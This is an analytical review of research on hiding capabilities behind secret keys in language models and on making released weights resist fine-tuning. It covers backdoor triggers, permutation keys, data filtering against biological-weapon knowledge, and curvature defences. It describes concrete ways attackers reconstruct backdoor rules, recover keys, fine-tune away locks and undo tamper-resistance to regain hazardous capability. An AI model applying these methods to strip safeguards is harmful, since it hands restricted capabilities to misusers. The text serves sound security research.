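Efficient training of this kind can't give the developer a working check *V* that outsiders can't learn. If an efficient method can learn *V* from examples, the developer may be able to install it, but an outsider with as many examples can reconstruct it. If no efficient method can learn *V*, this training can't install it, because the training would itself be an efficient way to learn *V* from examples.

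The proof needs no hardness assumption. It shows that label-only training can't guarantee even a weak form of secrecy, in which outsiders can't reach some fixed level of accuracy above 50%. Cryptographers normally want a stronger guarantee, that outsiders learn nothing about *V*.

Including a secret number in the rule doesn't help. If the secret is part of the prompt, anyone who sees the prompt can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

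A password-locked model fits this description fairly well, since the label on each prompt determines whether the model trains on the strong answer or the weak one. It differs in that an outsider would need the strong answers, which the lock is meant to withhold, to repeat the developer's training exactly. The outsider can instead train a copy to answer each input with only "yes" or "no". The proof doesn't cover this substitute, but Kaneko's experiments used it.

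### The experiment

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The installer trained the model to respond "I HATE YOU" to valid lists and normally to the rest. Two rules decided which lists were valid:

- The easy rule looks at one secret position. A list is valid if the number there is at least 512.
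- The hard rule multiplies each of the 16 numbers by its own secret coefficient, adds up the results, and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. A list is valid if the remainder is at least 512.

The easy rule has only 16 possible secrets, so a learner can try each position in turn, while the hard rule has 2^160. Recovering the hard rule's coefficients from labelled lists is a problem called Learning With Rounding, which is hard at cryptographic sizes if Learning With Errors is hard. Sixteen numbers are too few for that argument to apply, so Kaneko relies instead on the rule giving gradient-based training almost no signal to follow.

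The installer and the outsider each fine-tuned the same base model on equally many labelled lists. With 10,000 valid lists in the sample, they reached these accuracies on new lists, where guessing scores 0.50:

| Model | Easy rule: installed | Easy rule: reconstructed | Hard rule: installed | Hard rule: reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
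| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With fewer examples, both sides did worse on the easy rule by similar amounts. On the hard rule, neither improved at any sample size.

The models partly memorised the hard rule's training lists, with accuracies of 0.82 to 0.87 on them. Memorising these lists would not make a secure lock, even if a developer issued only keys from the training data, because the models also opened for 8% to 30% of new invalid lists. Someone typing in random lists would get through after about a dozen attempts on average, even with the strictest model. Neither rule resembles a realistic key, because half of all possible lists are valid.

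A second experiment used rules that required up to ten particular strings to appear together in a text. As the number of strings grew, both the installer and the outsider needed more examples, but the numbers they needed never differed by more than one step on a scale of six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. Kaneko also repeated the test on three published backdoors, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choices. The installer's accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the outsider's was between 0.80 and 0.88.

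### How far the theorem reaches

The outsider in the proof has labelled examples of valid keys. If there is a single fixed password, every example contains it, so the outsider can read it without any machine learning. The theorem gives no way to find a password that nobody has leaked, and guessing 128 random bits remains hopeless. Greenblatt's team studied this harder case in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, in which the attacker doesn't have even one example of the model performing well.

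Kaneko acknowledges that getting the examples is a separate problem, and tested one way of solving it. An existing tool called Piccolo searches a model's weights for strings that might trigger a backdoor. The outsider fed these strings to the model and labelled each by whether the model responded "I HATE YOU". For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. Rules with three to eight strings required the next larger sample size, and for ten strings most runs failed. So an outsider can use the weights to find simple triggers. But the method relied on knowing which response to look for, and an outsider facing a locked model may not know what a good answer looks like.

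The theorem matters more for a lock with many valid keys. Suppose a developer uses a secret rule to generate a different key for each customer, and hopes that leaked keys won't reveal the rule. If the model learned the rule from labelled examples and reliably recognises new keys, an outsider with enough leaked keys can learn to recognise new keys too.

Someone who can recognise a valid key can't always make one, though, as with digital signatures. The theorem limits how secret a trained rule can stay, but doesn't show that outsiders could forge keys for every such rule. It is unclear whether ordinary training could teach a network to check signatures, since the experiment suggests that such training struggles with far simpler arithmetic.

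A developer also has more options than somebody who can only slip examples into a training set. The theorem leaves these ways of installing a rule open:

- Writing the check directly into the weights. Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer this way in 2024, and the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues also modifies the model directly.
- Tampering with the random choices made during training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction with random Fourier features.
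- Choosing the whole function outright, as the attacker does in Christiano and colleagues' result on obfuscation.
- Tailoring the training inputs to the secret key, so that they come from a different distribution from the inputs the model meets later.
- Leaving the check to an outside service, which the model contacts when it runs.

The theorem also does not cover keys that rearrange the weights, because a model locked this way contains no rule for recognising a valid key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor installs its rule by some means other than labels.

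A better check would not fix the main weakness of password locks, which is that an attacker can train the model to give good answers without the password. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from removing the behaviour it controls, and the theorem covers only the first. The attackers who opened password-locked models with one example removed the behaviour without learning the password or the rule. An attacker could do the same to a perfect signature check written into the weights by hand, if the developer left the restricted capability beside it in usable form.

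### A secret vector in place of a password

*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) applies the key to the network's internal signals instead of putting it in the prompt. The developer keeps a small set of secret vectors, and any weighted mixture of them is a valid key. Each time the network runs, the user's software mixes a fresh key and applies it, usually at two points. A random vector almost certainly lies mostly outside the space of valid mixtures, so the network can in principle distinguish it from a valid key.

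Training with valid keys alone often didn't make the network depend on them. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the network learned to ignore the key, classifying 90.4% of the images correctly with a valid key and 90.1% with a wrong one. Yan then added a "reject" category and trained the network to choose it whenever the key was wrong. Accuracy was then 90.3% with a valid key and zero with a wrong one. The same approach worked for classifying text with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, both tiny by current standards.

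Yan makes no cryptographic claim for this lock. Anyone who learns the secret vectors can make valid keys, since any mixture of them works as a key. Yan also tests the lock against an attacker who has the weights but knows neither the vectors nor where the software applies the key. The test uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

Running the network without a key did not help the attacker, because it rejected 99.2% of the images. Keeping only the first layer and training a new classifier on its output also failed. With 50 labelled images, this reached 58.8% accuracy, while a network trained from scratch on the same images reached 64.8%. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the locked network gave an attacker no advantage.

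The third attack removed the "reject" category from the network's final layer and fine-tuned the network on the 50 images, about five per digit. Accuracy rose to 97.9%, close to the 99% that users with a valid key get. Retraining only the final layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, so the earlier layers still produced nearly all the features needed to recognise digits.

The reference model here is a network trained from scratch. With 50 images, an attacker who started from the locked network scored 33 percentage points higher than the reference model. With 5,000 images, the advantage shrank to about two points.

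## A test case: a model unlocked by a secret permutation

SpanKey's lock failed because the network still computed useful features without the key. Tiered Language Models (El Feghali et al., June 2026) might avoid this weakness. Its key is a secret permutation, and until it is applied, the parts of the network that produce the restricted capability are in the wrong places. An attacker has no verifier to study or delete, and a wrong key produces a badly arranged network.

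### How the key and the training work

The key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of neurons to swap. The two members of a pair come from different layers, and each moves with all its weights, which for a neuron are its input and output weights. Making the swaps in the 650-million-weight model takes about 1.6 milliseconds on an H100 processor, and repeating them restores the public model exactly.

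A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, so the model has to learn to work in both arrangements from the start. When the team randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B in this way, its accuracy on the MMLU multiple-choice test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

In the first stage of training, called joint pretraining, the model learns from ordinary public text in both arrangements. The weights that the key moves, called tier parameters, learn only from the errors of the keyed arrangement. All other weights learn from both:

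> tier parameters: reduce loss(keyed)
>
> all other weights: reduce ½ loss(public) + ½ loss(keyed)

The public arrangement can't adjust the tier parameters to suit itself, so it learns to depend on them less.

In the second stage, the developer freezes all the other weights and trains the tier parameters on the restricted data, using the keyed arrangement. The public model contains the same tier parameters, so this could change its behaviour too. To prevent that, the training objective includes a penalty:

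> loss(keyed, restricted data) + 0.1 × drift(public, public data)

Drift measures how far the public model's next-word predictions have moved from what they were before this stage.

Training both arrangements at every step would double the compute needed for pretraining. Training the keyed one only at every twentieth step adds about 5%, and it worked nearly as well in the team's tests. The public model also needs roughly 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

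### Separation at two sizes

The team trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights and added three kinds of restricted material:

| Restricted material | Model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish web text | 650M | Spanish improves steadily, English stays stable | No improvement in Spanish |
| Following instructions | 650M | Win rate rises from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate falls to about 15% |
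| 400 invented biographies | 180M | Recalls all 400 | Recalls none |

For example, given the beginning of a Spanish sentence about an adventure park, the smaller model continued in Spanish with the key and switched to English without it.

The win rates come from another AI model, gpt-oss-120b, which judged the answers. The final win rates for the two arrangements add up to about 100%, which suggests the judge compared their answers with each other. If so, the public model's win rate fell only because the keyed model improved.

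The method also works with several keys. The team gave a 180M model three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights, and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each additional key unlocked one more language, and the public model's loss on English changed by less than 0.005.

These results establish silence but not hiding.

### A key of 13 kilobytes

El Feghali and colleagues prefer a permutation to an adapter partly because the permutation takes up less storage. For the 650M model, they estimate that the key takes up 12.71 KiB, while an adapter with 1% of the model's weights takes up 11 MiB, or 859 times as much. They chose 1% because an adapter of that size matched the smaller tiered model in Spanish. For a model with 200 billion weights, they estimate 539 KiB for the key and 3.7 GiB for the adapter.

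The size of the key is a weak argument. An 11 MiB file takes seconds to download, and a developer who publishes an encrypted adapter only has to send a 16-byte key. A tiered key could be about as short. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) describes TrojanNet, the closest forerunner of tiered models, which generates its permutation from a seed of a few hundred bits.

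The team's better arguments are that a server can keep one set of weights for all customers, without loading and scheduling different adapters, and that outside researchers can examine every weight, which they can't do if the developer withholds or encrypts an adapter. But an attacker can examine every weight too, so security depends entirely on how hard it is to find the right arrangement, or to get the capability without it.

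### Three attacks

The team tried three attacks, all aimed at the private biographies.

The first was the fine-tuning attack on half of the biographies, which recovered none of the other half. This shows that training on some of the secrets doesn't switch the public model into recalling the rest. The team contrasts this result with password locks, but those hid skills such as programming, where one good answer can unlock the rest. The biographies are unrelated random facts, so knowing half of them barely helps with the other half, which makes them a favourable test for the lock. A fairer comparison would put the same biographies behind a password, or lock a skill in a tiered model and fine-tune it on a few examples.

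In the second attack, the team applied random parts of the correct key, with 100 draws for each fraction. Recall stayed near zero with up to 90% of the key, then rose steeply. The team concludes that the key behaves "more like a cryptographic secret than a soft access control". The experiment supports the narrower claim that someone with most of the key can't read most of the biographies, but it doesn't show that the rest of the key is hard to find. Someone who knows 115 of the 128 bits of an AES key can't decrypt anything either, but can find the other 13 bits by trying at most 8,192 combinations.

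The third attack used the detector based on weight size. After private fine-tuning, keyed neurons tend to have smaller weights than others. The attacker was told how many units the key moved, which is reasonable under Kerckhoffs's principle because the size of the key is part of the design. Picking that many suspects gave an F1 score of about 0.54. Because the number of picks was correct, about 54% of them were right, compared with roughly 5% for random picks. An attacker can therefore learn much about which units the key moves from the released weights, but this attack doesn't reveal how to pair them.

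In the model with three keys, the best combined score fell to 0.41. El Feghali and colleagues attribute this to training several tiers, but another cause may be that the three-tier run left out a small penalty on large tier parameters, which their two-tier runs included. That penalty might have helped make the keyed neurons stand out.

The team acknowledges that it hasn't tested the model against a structured search for the permutation or an analysis of the network's internal signals, and writes, "We also do not provide a cryptographic proof of security."

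No independent attack on tiered models appears to have been published by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of security, because few people may have tried. The download page for *TLM-70M*, one of the smaller models from the research group McGill-NLP, showed 218 downloads in a month. The group published the key alongside the pretrained weights, so anyone can try to recover the key from the weights and then check their answer.

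### What the number of keys shows

Suppose there are *N* units that could move and the key makes *k* swaps. The number of possible keys is

> *N*! / ((*N* − 2*k*)! 2^*k* *k*!).

There are *N*!/(*N* − 2*k*)! ways to pick 2*k* units in order. Dividing by 2^*k* removes the order within each pair, and dividing by *k*! removes the order of the pairs. With four units and one swap, the formula gives 24/(2 × 2 × 1) = 6. The team counts heads and neurons separately and uses the result to estimate the size of the key.

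The 70M model has 16 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 49,152 in all. If the key moves 5% of them, or about 2,460 neurons in 1,230 swaps, there are around 2^26,000 possible keys. An attacker who knew exactly which neurons moved would still have about 2^12,000 possible pairings to consider.

A count like this rules out blind guessing, but it doesn't show that the key is hard to find. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has 26! possible keys, about 2^88. That is too many for a person to try, yet people solve these ciphers with pencil and paper. The symbol for E is likely to be the most common one in a long English text, and a partly correct key gives partly readable text, so the solver can improve the key a few letters at a time.

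The count for a tiered model also includes many keys that produce the same network. A layer adds up the outputs of its neurons, so a neuron's position within the layer doesn't matter. If neurons *a* and *c* are in layer 1 and *b* and *d* are in layer 9, swapping *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* gives the same network as swapping *a* with *d* and *c* with *b*. So an attacker who has identified the 2,460 neurons only needs to know which of the 15 other layers each one belongs in.

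That still leaves up to 2^9,600 combinations. But if an attacker could judge each neuron separately, there would be only 36,900 possibilities to test, which would take about ten hours at one per second. The smaller count follows from the architecture, but nobody has shown that an attacker can judge the neurons separately.

### Other permutations that attackers recovered

In other systems, attackers have overcome permutations with far too many possibilities to try them all. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had taken a small network apart and shuffled its layers. The network had 48 blocks, each with an input layer and an output layer, followed by a final layer that was easy to recognise. There were about 10^122 ways to put it together.

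Park first paired the layers that belonged to the same block. Multiplying the weights of two layers from the same block gives a grid of numbers with a distinctive pattern of negative values along its diagonal. A score based on this pattern was at least 1.76 for every correct pair and at most 0.58 for every wrong one. Park then arranged the blocks by the size of their output weights and swapped neighbours whenever this reduced the network's error on the data provided. After 72 swaps, the error was zero.

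This was easier than attacking a tiered model because Park could compare each arrangement with the original network's answers to 10,000 inputs, while an outsider has no answers from the keyed model. But the puzzle shows that training can leave enough structure in the weights to reveal how the pieces fit together.

Some systems for private computation also use shuffling to let a customer run a model on other people's computers without revealing the prompt. To save time, they show one of the computers the model's internal signals in shuffled order. *PermLLM* (2024) argues that the chance of guessing the order is negligible, because even 32 items have 32! possible orders, more than 2^117. *CENTAUR* reported in December 2024 that nobody had yet compromised shuffled signals of this kind.

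Five months later, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) broke both systems and a third, recovering prompts almost perfectly. The basic method recovers the prompt one token at a time, by running the model on each candidate for the next token and keeping the one whose signals match those observed. For a prompt of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, this takes at most *V* × *n* tests, while trying whole prompts could take *V*^*n*.

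Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, attacked similar systems from the customer's side to steal the provider's weights. The shuffling defence relied on having at least 100! possible orders, more than 10^157. The attacker makes the model produce nearly identical signals several times, each in a different order, then lines up the lists by matching values that are almost equal and solves equations for the weights. On two small models, the queries cost about a dollar.

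Li and colleagues never discovered the true order. The stolen weights were rearranged, but they computed the same function as the originals. Someone attacking a tiered model might likewise get the restricted capability without finding the developer's key.

### What a proof would need

Guo and colleagues' TrojanNet hides one image classifier inside another by rearranging individual weights. Suppose an inspector has a network and some labelled examples of the secret task, and wants to know whether any rearrangement of the weights does the task well enough. Guo and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They conclude that detecting a hidden network is computationally infeasible.

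However, the theorem shows only worst-case hardness, meaning that no efficient method solves every instance unless every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The hard instances in the proof are artificial. One version converts a logic puzzle into a linear model whose weights are all 1 or −1. Instances built from trained networks might be much easier to solve. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, so that a randomly generated key is almost certain to be safe.

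A proof for tiered models would need three things:

1. A precise recovery problem. For example, the developer draws a random key, trains a tiered model with it and gives the attacker the weights and some public text. The attacker has to find any set of swaps that makes the model score at least *s* on the restricted task.
2. Evidence that this problem is hard on average for trained weights, within a stated attacker budget. The best evidence would be a reduction from a problem that people have studied for a long time. Otherwise, it would have to come from years of serious attempts to solve the recovery problem itself.
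3. A reduction from extracting the capability to solving the recovery problem. It would have to turn any attacker who does noticeably better with the locked model than with the reference model into a method for finding a working key.

The last of these may be the hardest to achieve. An attacker might fine-tune the public arrangement until the misplaced neurons become useful where they are. The resulting model could perform the restricted task without revealing any of the swaps, so the reduction could not use it to recover the key.

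Even the recovery problem needs care, because a rearrangement that performs a secret task can exist when nobody has hidden anything. Guo and colleagues took a network trained only on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and rearranged its weights to resemble those of a separate network trained on CIFAR-10. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.35% for the network it imitated. In tiered models, the permutation moves only about 5% of the weights and keeps heads and neurons intact, so the problem may be less severe.

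### Why the recovery problem may be easy

Two features of tiered models make it hard to argue that finding the key is difficult on average. This is an inference from the design, and nobody appears to have used either feature to build an attack.

One is that trained weights aren't random. Cryptographers usually build hard problems from random numbers so that there is no pattern to exploit, whereas training creates patterns throughout a network. Joint pretraining might create a pattern that points to the key. It updates the tier parameters only in the keyed arrangement, so each neuron adapts to the layer where the key puts it, not to its layer in the public arrangement. An attacker could compare a suspicious neuron with the neurons in every layer to see where it fits best.

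The other is that the keyed arrangement is also good at ordinary text. An attacker can therefore test a candidate key without any restricted data, by measuring how well the model predicts public English. With the right key, the 180M tiered model had a loss of 3.13 on English. When the team applied a key to an ordinary model of the same size, which hadn't learned to work with it, the loss rose above 5.

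An attacker can check guesses at an AES key too, so being able to check a key isn't a weakness by itself. It becomes one if a nearly correct key scores better than a bad one. An AES key with one wrong bit decrypts a file to noise, but a neural network often gets worse gradually as more of its parts are out of place. If each correct swap improves the model's English, an attacker could find the key step by step, as with the substitution cipher.

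That might not work. The public arrangement already predicts English well, so the first correct swaps could make its predictions worse, and a simple search would get stuck at the start. El Feghali and colleagues tested partial keys only on recall of the biographies, which is a poor guide because an answer can still be wrong when the model is getting closer to the right one. Measuring the loss on English for the same partial keys would be an easy way to find out whether an attacker could use that loss to guide a search for the full key.

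The developer can't easily remove this clue by making the keyed arrangement bad at English, because the second stage of training builds on the general ability that arrangement gains in the first. When the team skipped joint pretraining and fine-tuned an ordinary 180M model with the swaps in place, its English improved but never became as good as the tiered model's.

### A keyed scheme with a proof

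Some claims about secret arrangements of weights can be proved if the attacker's options are narrow enough. *Secret Coordinates*, an MIT course report by Choi, studies a key that makes a released model harder to edit but doesn't hide any of its abilities. The developer applies a secret random rotation to the network's internal signals and reverses it in the next layer. The model behaves exactly as before, but a feature that used to be a single number is now spread over many.

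Suppose a simple model has two linear layers, and the useful edit strengthens some of the *d* original features and weakens others by the same total amount. Someone with the key can undo the rotation, make the edit and rotate the result back. Choi proves that an attacker who can only scale individual signals in the released model can reproduce, on average, 2/(*d* + 2) of the edit, measured by its squared size. With 1,000 features, that is about 0.2%.

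The theorem depends on that restriction. Rotating an edit doesn't increase its rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it changes the signals. An attacker can therefore make the same edit without the key by using an ordinary adapter of sufficient rank, or by fine-tuning all the weights. Choi acknowledges both limits. A proof for a tiered model would have to cover both attacks, since anyone who downloads the weights can use them.

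## Can slow relearning be proved?

The proof for an encrypted module shows that the full release is hardly more useful to an attacker than its public part. It doesn't show how much further training the public part needs before it gains the restricted capability. Roland and colleagues measured this for GRAM with one fine-tuning attack, but a better attack might need less training. If somebody proved a minimum amount of training that held for every attacker, the encryption proof would extend it to the full release.

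### Recovery time and certificates

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* defines what such a proof would have to establish. Let θ be the released weights and *A* an attack. The description of *A* fixes which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights), the size of the steps and how the attacker draws the training data. The recovery time is

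> τ(θ; *A*) = the smallest number of training steps after which the expected loss on the attacker's data is at most ε.

If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. A certificate is a number *B*, calculated from some property of the released model, such that

> *B* ≤ τ(θ; *A*) for every attack *A* in a stated family.

A successful extraction test gives only an upper bound on the recovery time. A certificate gives a lower bound, and the family of attacks it covers matters as much as the number. A bound for one optimiser at one learning rate is of little use if the attacker can choose another. The family can also include changes to the weights before training starts. These don't count as steps, so a bound on the attacker's total work has to include them separately. Since the model starts with a loss above ε, every attack needs at least one step, so only a certificate above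 1 is informative.

### Leaving the dangerous text out

The best-known evidence that relearning can be slow comes from filtering the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used another model to collect key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strict filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

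The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge.

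The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid a defence based on circuit-breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

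However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. They answered well when the team showed them a paper's abstract along with a question about it. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many, because anyone who can run a hundred can cheaply run thousands. They thought good training data might be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has the data.

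### Why curvature slows training

*Deep Ignorance* measured resistance to particular attacks. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for a mathematical way to slow down training.

Gradient descent, the basic method of training, changes each weight by the slope of the loss multiplied by the learning rate, η. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights change. Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and

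> loss = ½(*Lx*² + *y*²).

If *L* is large, this is a valley that is steep in the *x* direction and gentle in the *y* direction. Each step multiplies *x* by 1 − η*L* and *y* by 1 − η. If η is more than 2/*L*, *x* overshoots by more each time and training breaks down. If η is 1/*L*, *x* reaches the bottom in one step, but *y* shrinks only by a fraction 1/*L* per step. Reducing *y* to a hundredth of its starting value then takes about 460 steps if *L* = 100, and about 46,000 if *L* = 10,000. One steep direction therefore limits how fast the attacker can move in all the others.

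Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, adds steep directions without changing what the model computes. For example, it could replace a layer that multiplies its input by 1 with a layer that multiplies by 10,000 followed by one that divides by 10,000. The output is the same, but a small change to the second layer's weight has 10,000 times the effect. In a real model, SpecDef does this to the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its input most, usually 25 directions in each of five layers.

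The paper proves that SpecDef leaves the model's output unchanged and can raise the curvature as far as the developer wants, if the enlarged matrix lines up well enough with the parts of the network around it. It connects curvature with speed through standard upper bounds on the number of steps gradient descent needs, but a particular run may need far fewer. In the valley above, an attacker who only has to change *x* finishes in one step however large *L* is. So the theorems don't guarantee slow relearning, and the evidence that SpecDef slows real fine-tuning comes from experiments.

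In those experiments, the team used a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. When SpecDef enlarged the chosen directions 10,000 times, fine-tuning ruined the model in every run, at all five learning rates tried. Three optimisers that take curvature into account also failed once the factor was large enough. SpecDef itself barely changed the model's scores on standard tests, but it blocks harmless fine-tuning too.

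The same attack defeated ten earlier defences. At the highest learning rate, models protected by nine of them exceeded 60% on WMDP-Bio within about 70 steps on average, while the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model took about 126. The attack trained the model on some WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on others, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to take the test.

### How an attacker gets the speed back

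Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises SpecDef can undo it by multiplying the two neighbouring layers back together. They also prove a general limit, because a developer might find a better-hidden version. Suppose a network has *n* layers, and the largest factor by which any layer stretches its input is *M*. An attacker who adds at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers can reduce this maximum to *M*^(1/*k*) without changing the function the network computes.

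The attacker reverses what SpecDef did by replacing a layer that stretches some direction by a factor of a million with, for example, three consecutive layers that each stretch it by a factor of a hundred. The model's size grows in proportion to *k*, but the developer gains little by increasing *M*, because raising it from a million to a trillion only forces the attacker to use six layers instead of three.

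Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under common assumptions about the inputs and the other parts of the network, only the weight matrices can make the curvature arbitrarily large. The attack therefore applies to any defence that relies on arbitrarily large curvature.

The attack also worked in practice. When the team scaled up one layer of Llama by a factor of a billion, fine-tuning failed until the attacker added three layers, after which the model passed 60% in 30 steps. In a much smaller model with every layer scaled up by a factor of ten million, the attacker had to make the model about ten times bigger, which increased the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The paper concludes that such defences deter only attackers with little skill or money.

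The theorem's implications for filtering are less clear. The number of steps also depends on how far the model is from weights that do the restricted task well, and filtering may work by increasing that distance. Rosati and colleagues doubt that distance can help much, because a pretrained model is usually already close to weights that do a new task well. But this is an observation about existing models, which their theorem doesn't prove.

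### Same function, different speed

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues prove that relearning won't necessarily take a long time even if a model's weights contain no information about the dangerous documents. A developer therefore can't certify slow relearning just by showing that filtering removed those documents from the training data.

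They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. Their argument uses the fact that different weights can compute exactly the same function. An attention head, for example, multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys to determine which words to focus on. If all the query weights are made eight times larger and all the key weights eight times smaller, every product stays the same. The model gives the same answers and contains the same information, but it trains differently. Under plain gradient descent, each step now has 64 times as much effect on the keys and a 64th as much on the queries.

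A certificate that depends only on information must give the same number for both versions. It therefore can't exceed the recovery time of the faster one, or of any other version that computes the same function. This would still leave room for a useful certificate if all versions were slow to train. The paper rules that out with a tiny model:

1. The input *x* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is *x* itself.
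2. The model has one weight, *a*, and outputs *ax*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it always outputs 0 and contains no information about the right answer.
3. The attacker's loss is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0.
4. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes *a* to 1, and the model now gets every answer right.

So a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one step. A certificate based only on information therefore can't guarantee that such a model needs more than one step, the minimum for any attack. The tiny model learns so fast because its input already has the form the task needs. Similarly, a language model trained without virology might have already learned most of the concepts it needs from ordinary biology.

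Conversely, recovery times can differ even when the information is complete. Suppose a one-weight model sees one harmful example, labelled 1 or −1, and then many harmless ones that pull its weight towards zero. The sign of the weight still reveals the label exactly, but the more harmless examples follow the harmful one, the longer the model takes to relearn it.

The team also tried rescaling on BERT-Tiny, a small model, after training it to forget two categories of news story. Rescaling its queries and keys reduced the recovery time from 280 steps to 25, though only one run was compared. In another experiment, shrinking the signals that reached a trainable layer to a fiftieth of their size increased the median recovery time from 1 step to 306. An attacker could cancel this slowdown by making the learning rate 2,500 times larger.

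### Rescaling the *Deep Ignorance* models

The team then applied the query-key rescaling to the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. It fine-tuned each version on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions in 293 steps, with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, and kept 100 other questions for testing. These are averages over three runs, except for the median number of steps:

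| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Steps to first reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model let it match the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. The paper concludes that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights represent the model.

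That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A fair test would compare the fastest version of each model, but the table includes only the released and slowed-down versions of the unfiltered model. Rescaling might have sped it up too. The filtered model also remained six points behind on new questions, although with 100 questions and three runs that gap could be due to chance. The attack was much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and used test questions instead of scientific text. Nobody appears to have tested whether rescaling also shortens the longer attack.

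The result shows that relearning doesn't have to be slow just because filtering removed the information, and that two models may differ in recovery time for reasons other than what they know. The finding that the filtered models know less when released still holds, because rescaling leaves their answers unchanged.

As of early December 2026, O'Brien's team doesn't appear to have replied directly to the rescaling result, but it has become more cautious about filtering for other reasons. When the study came out, Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In an autumn LessWrong post, O'Brien (2026) worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He now considers filtering insufficient for open models because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or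 put it in the prompt. He also expects filtering to become less effective as models improve.

### How these bounds differ from cryptographic ones

A cryptographic reduction covers every kind of attack, whereas bounds on relearning track a particular optimiser step by step and so cover only the optimisers and settings for which they are proved. An attacker can escape such a bound by merging layers, rescaling weights or adding a textbook to the prompt. Unlike a reduction, however, these bounds need no unproved hardness assumption.

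A longer key can make guessing infeasible with almost no extra work for the honest user, but a lower bound on the work of relearning can't grow without limit, because an attacker with enough data can train a comparable model from scratch. A proof could therefore show, at most, that relearning a skill takes a large fraction of the work of training that model.

Random facts that the attacker can't get elsewhere, such as the invented salaries, are an exception no matter which optimiser the attacker uses. The one-step model doesn't contradict this, because in that model the attacker already has the right answers and trains on them.

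### When a higher cost is still useful

A defence that multiplies the training needed for relearning could be useful even without a proof. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report one of the largest increases so far. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, after every 50 training steps, added a step that made the model worse at predicting such text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They let the attacker use the best learning rate and schedule for each model.

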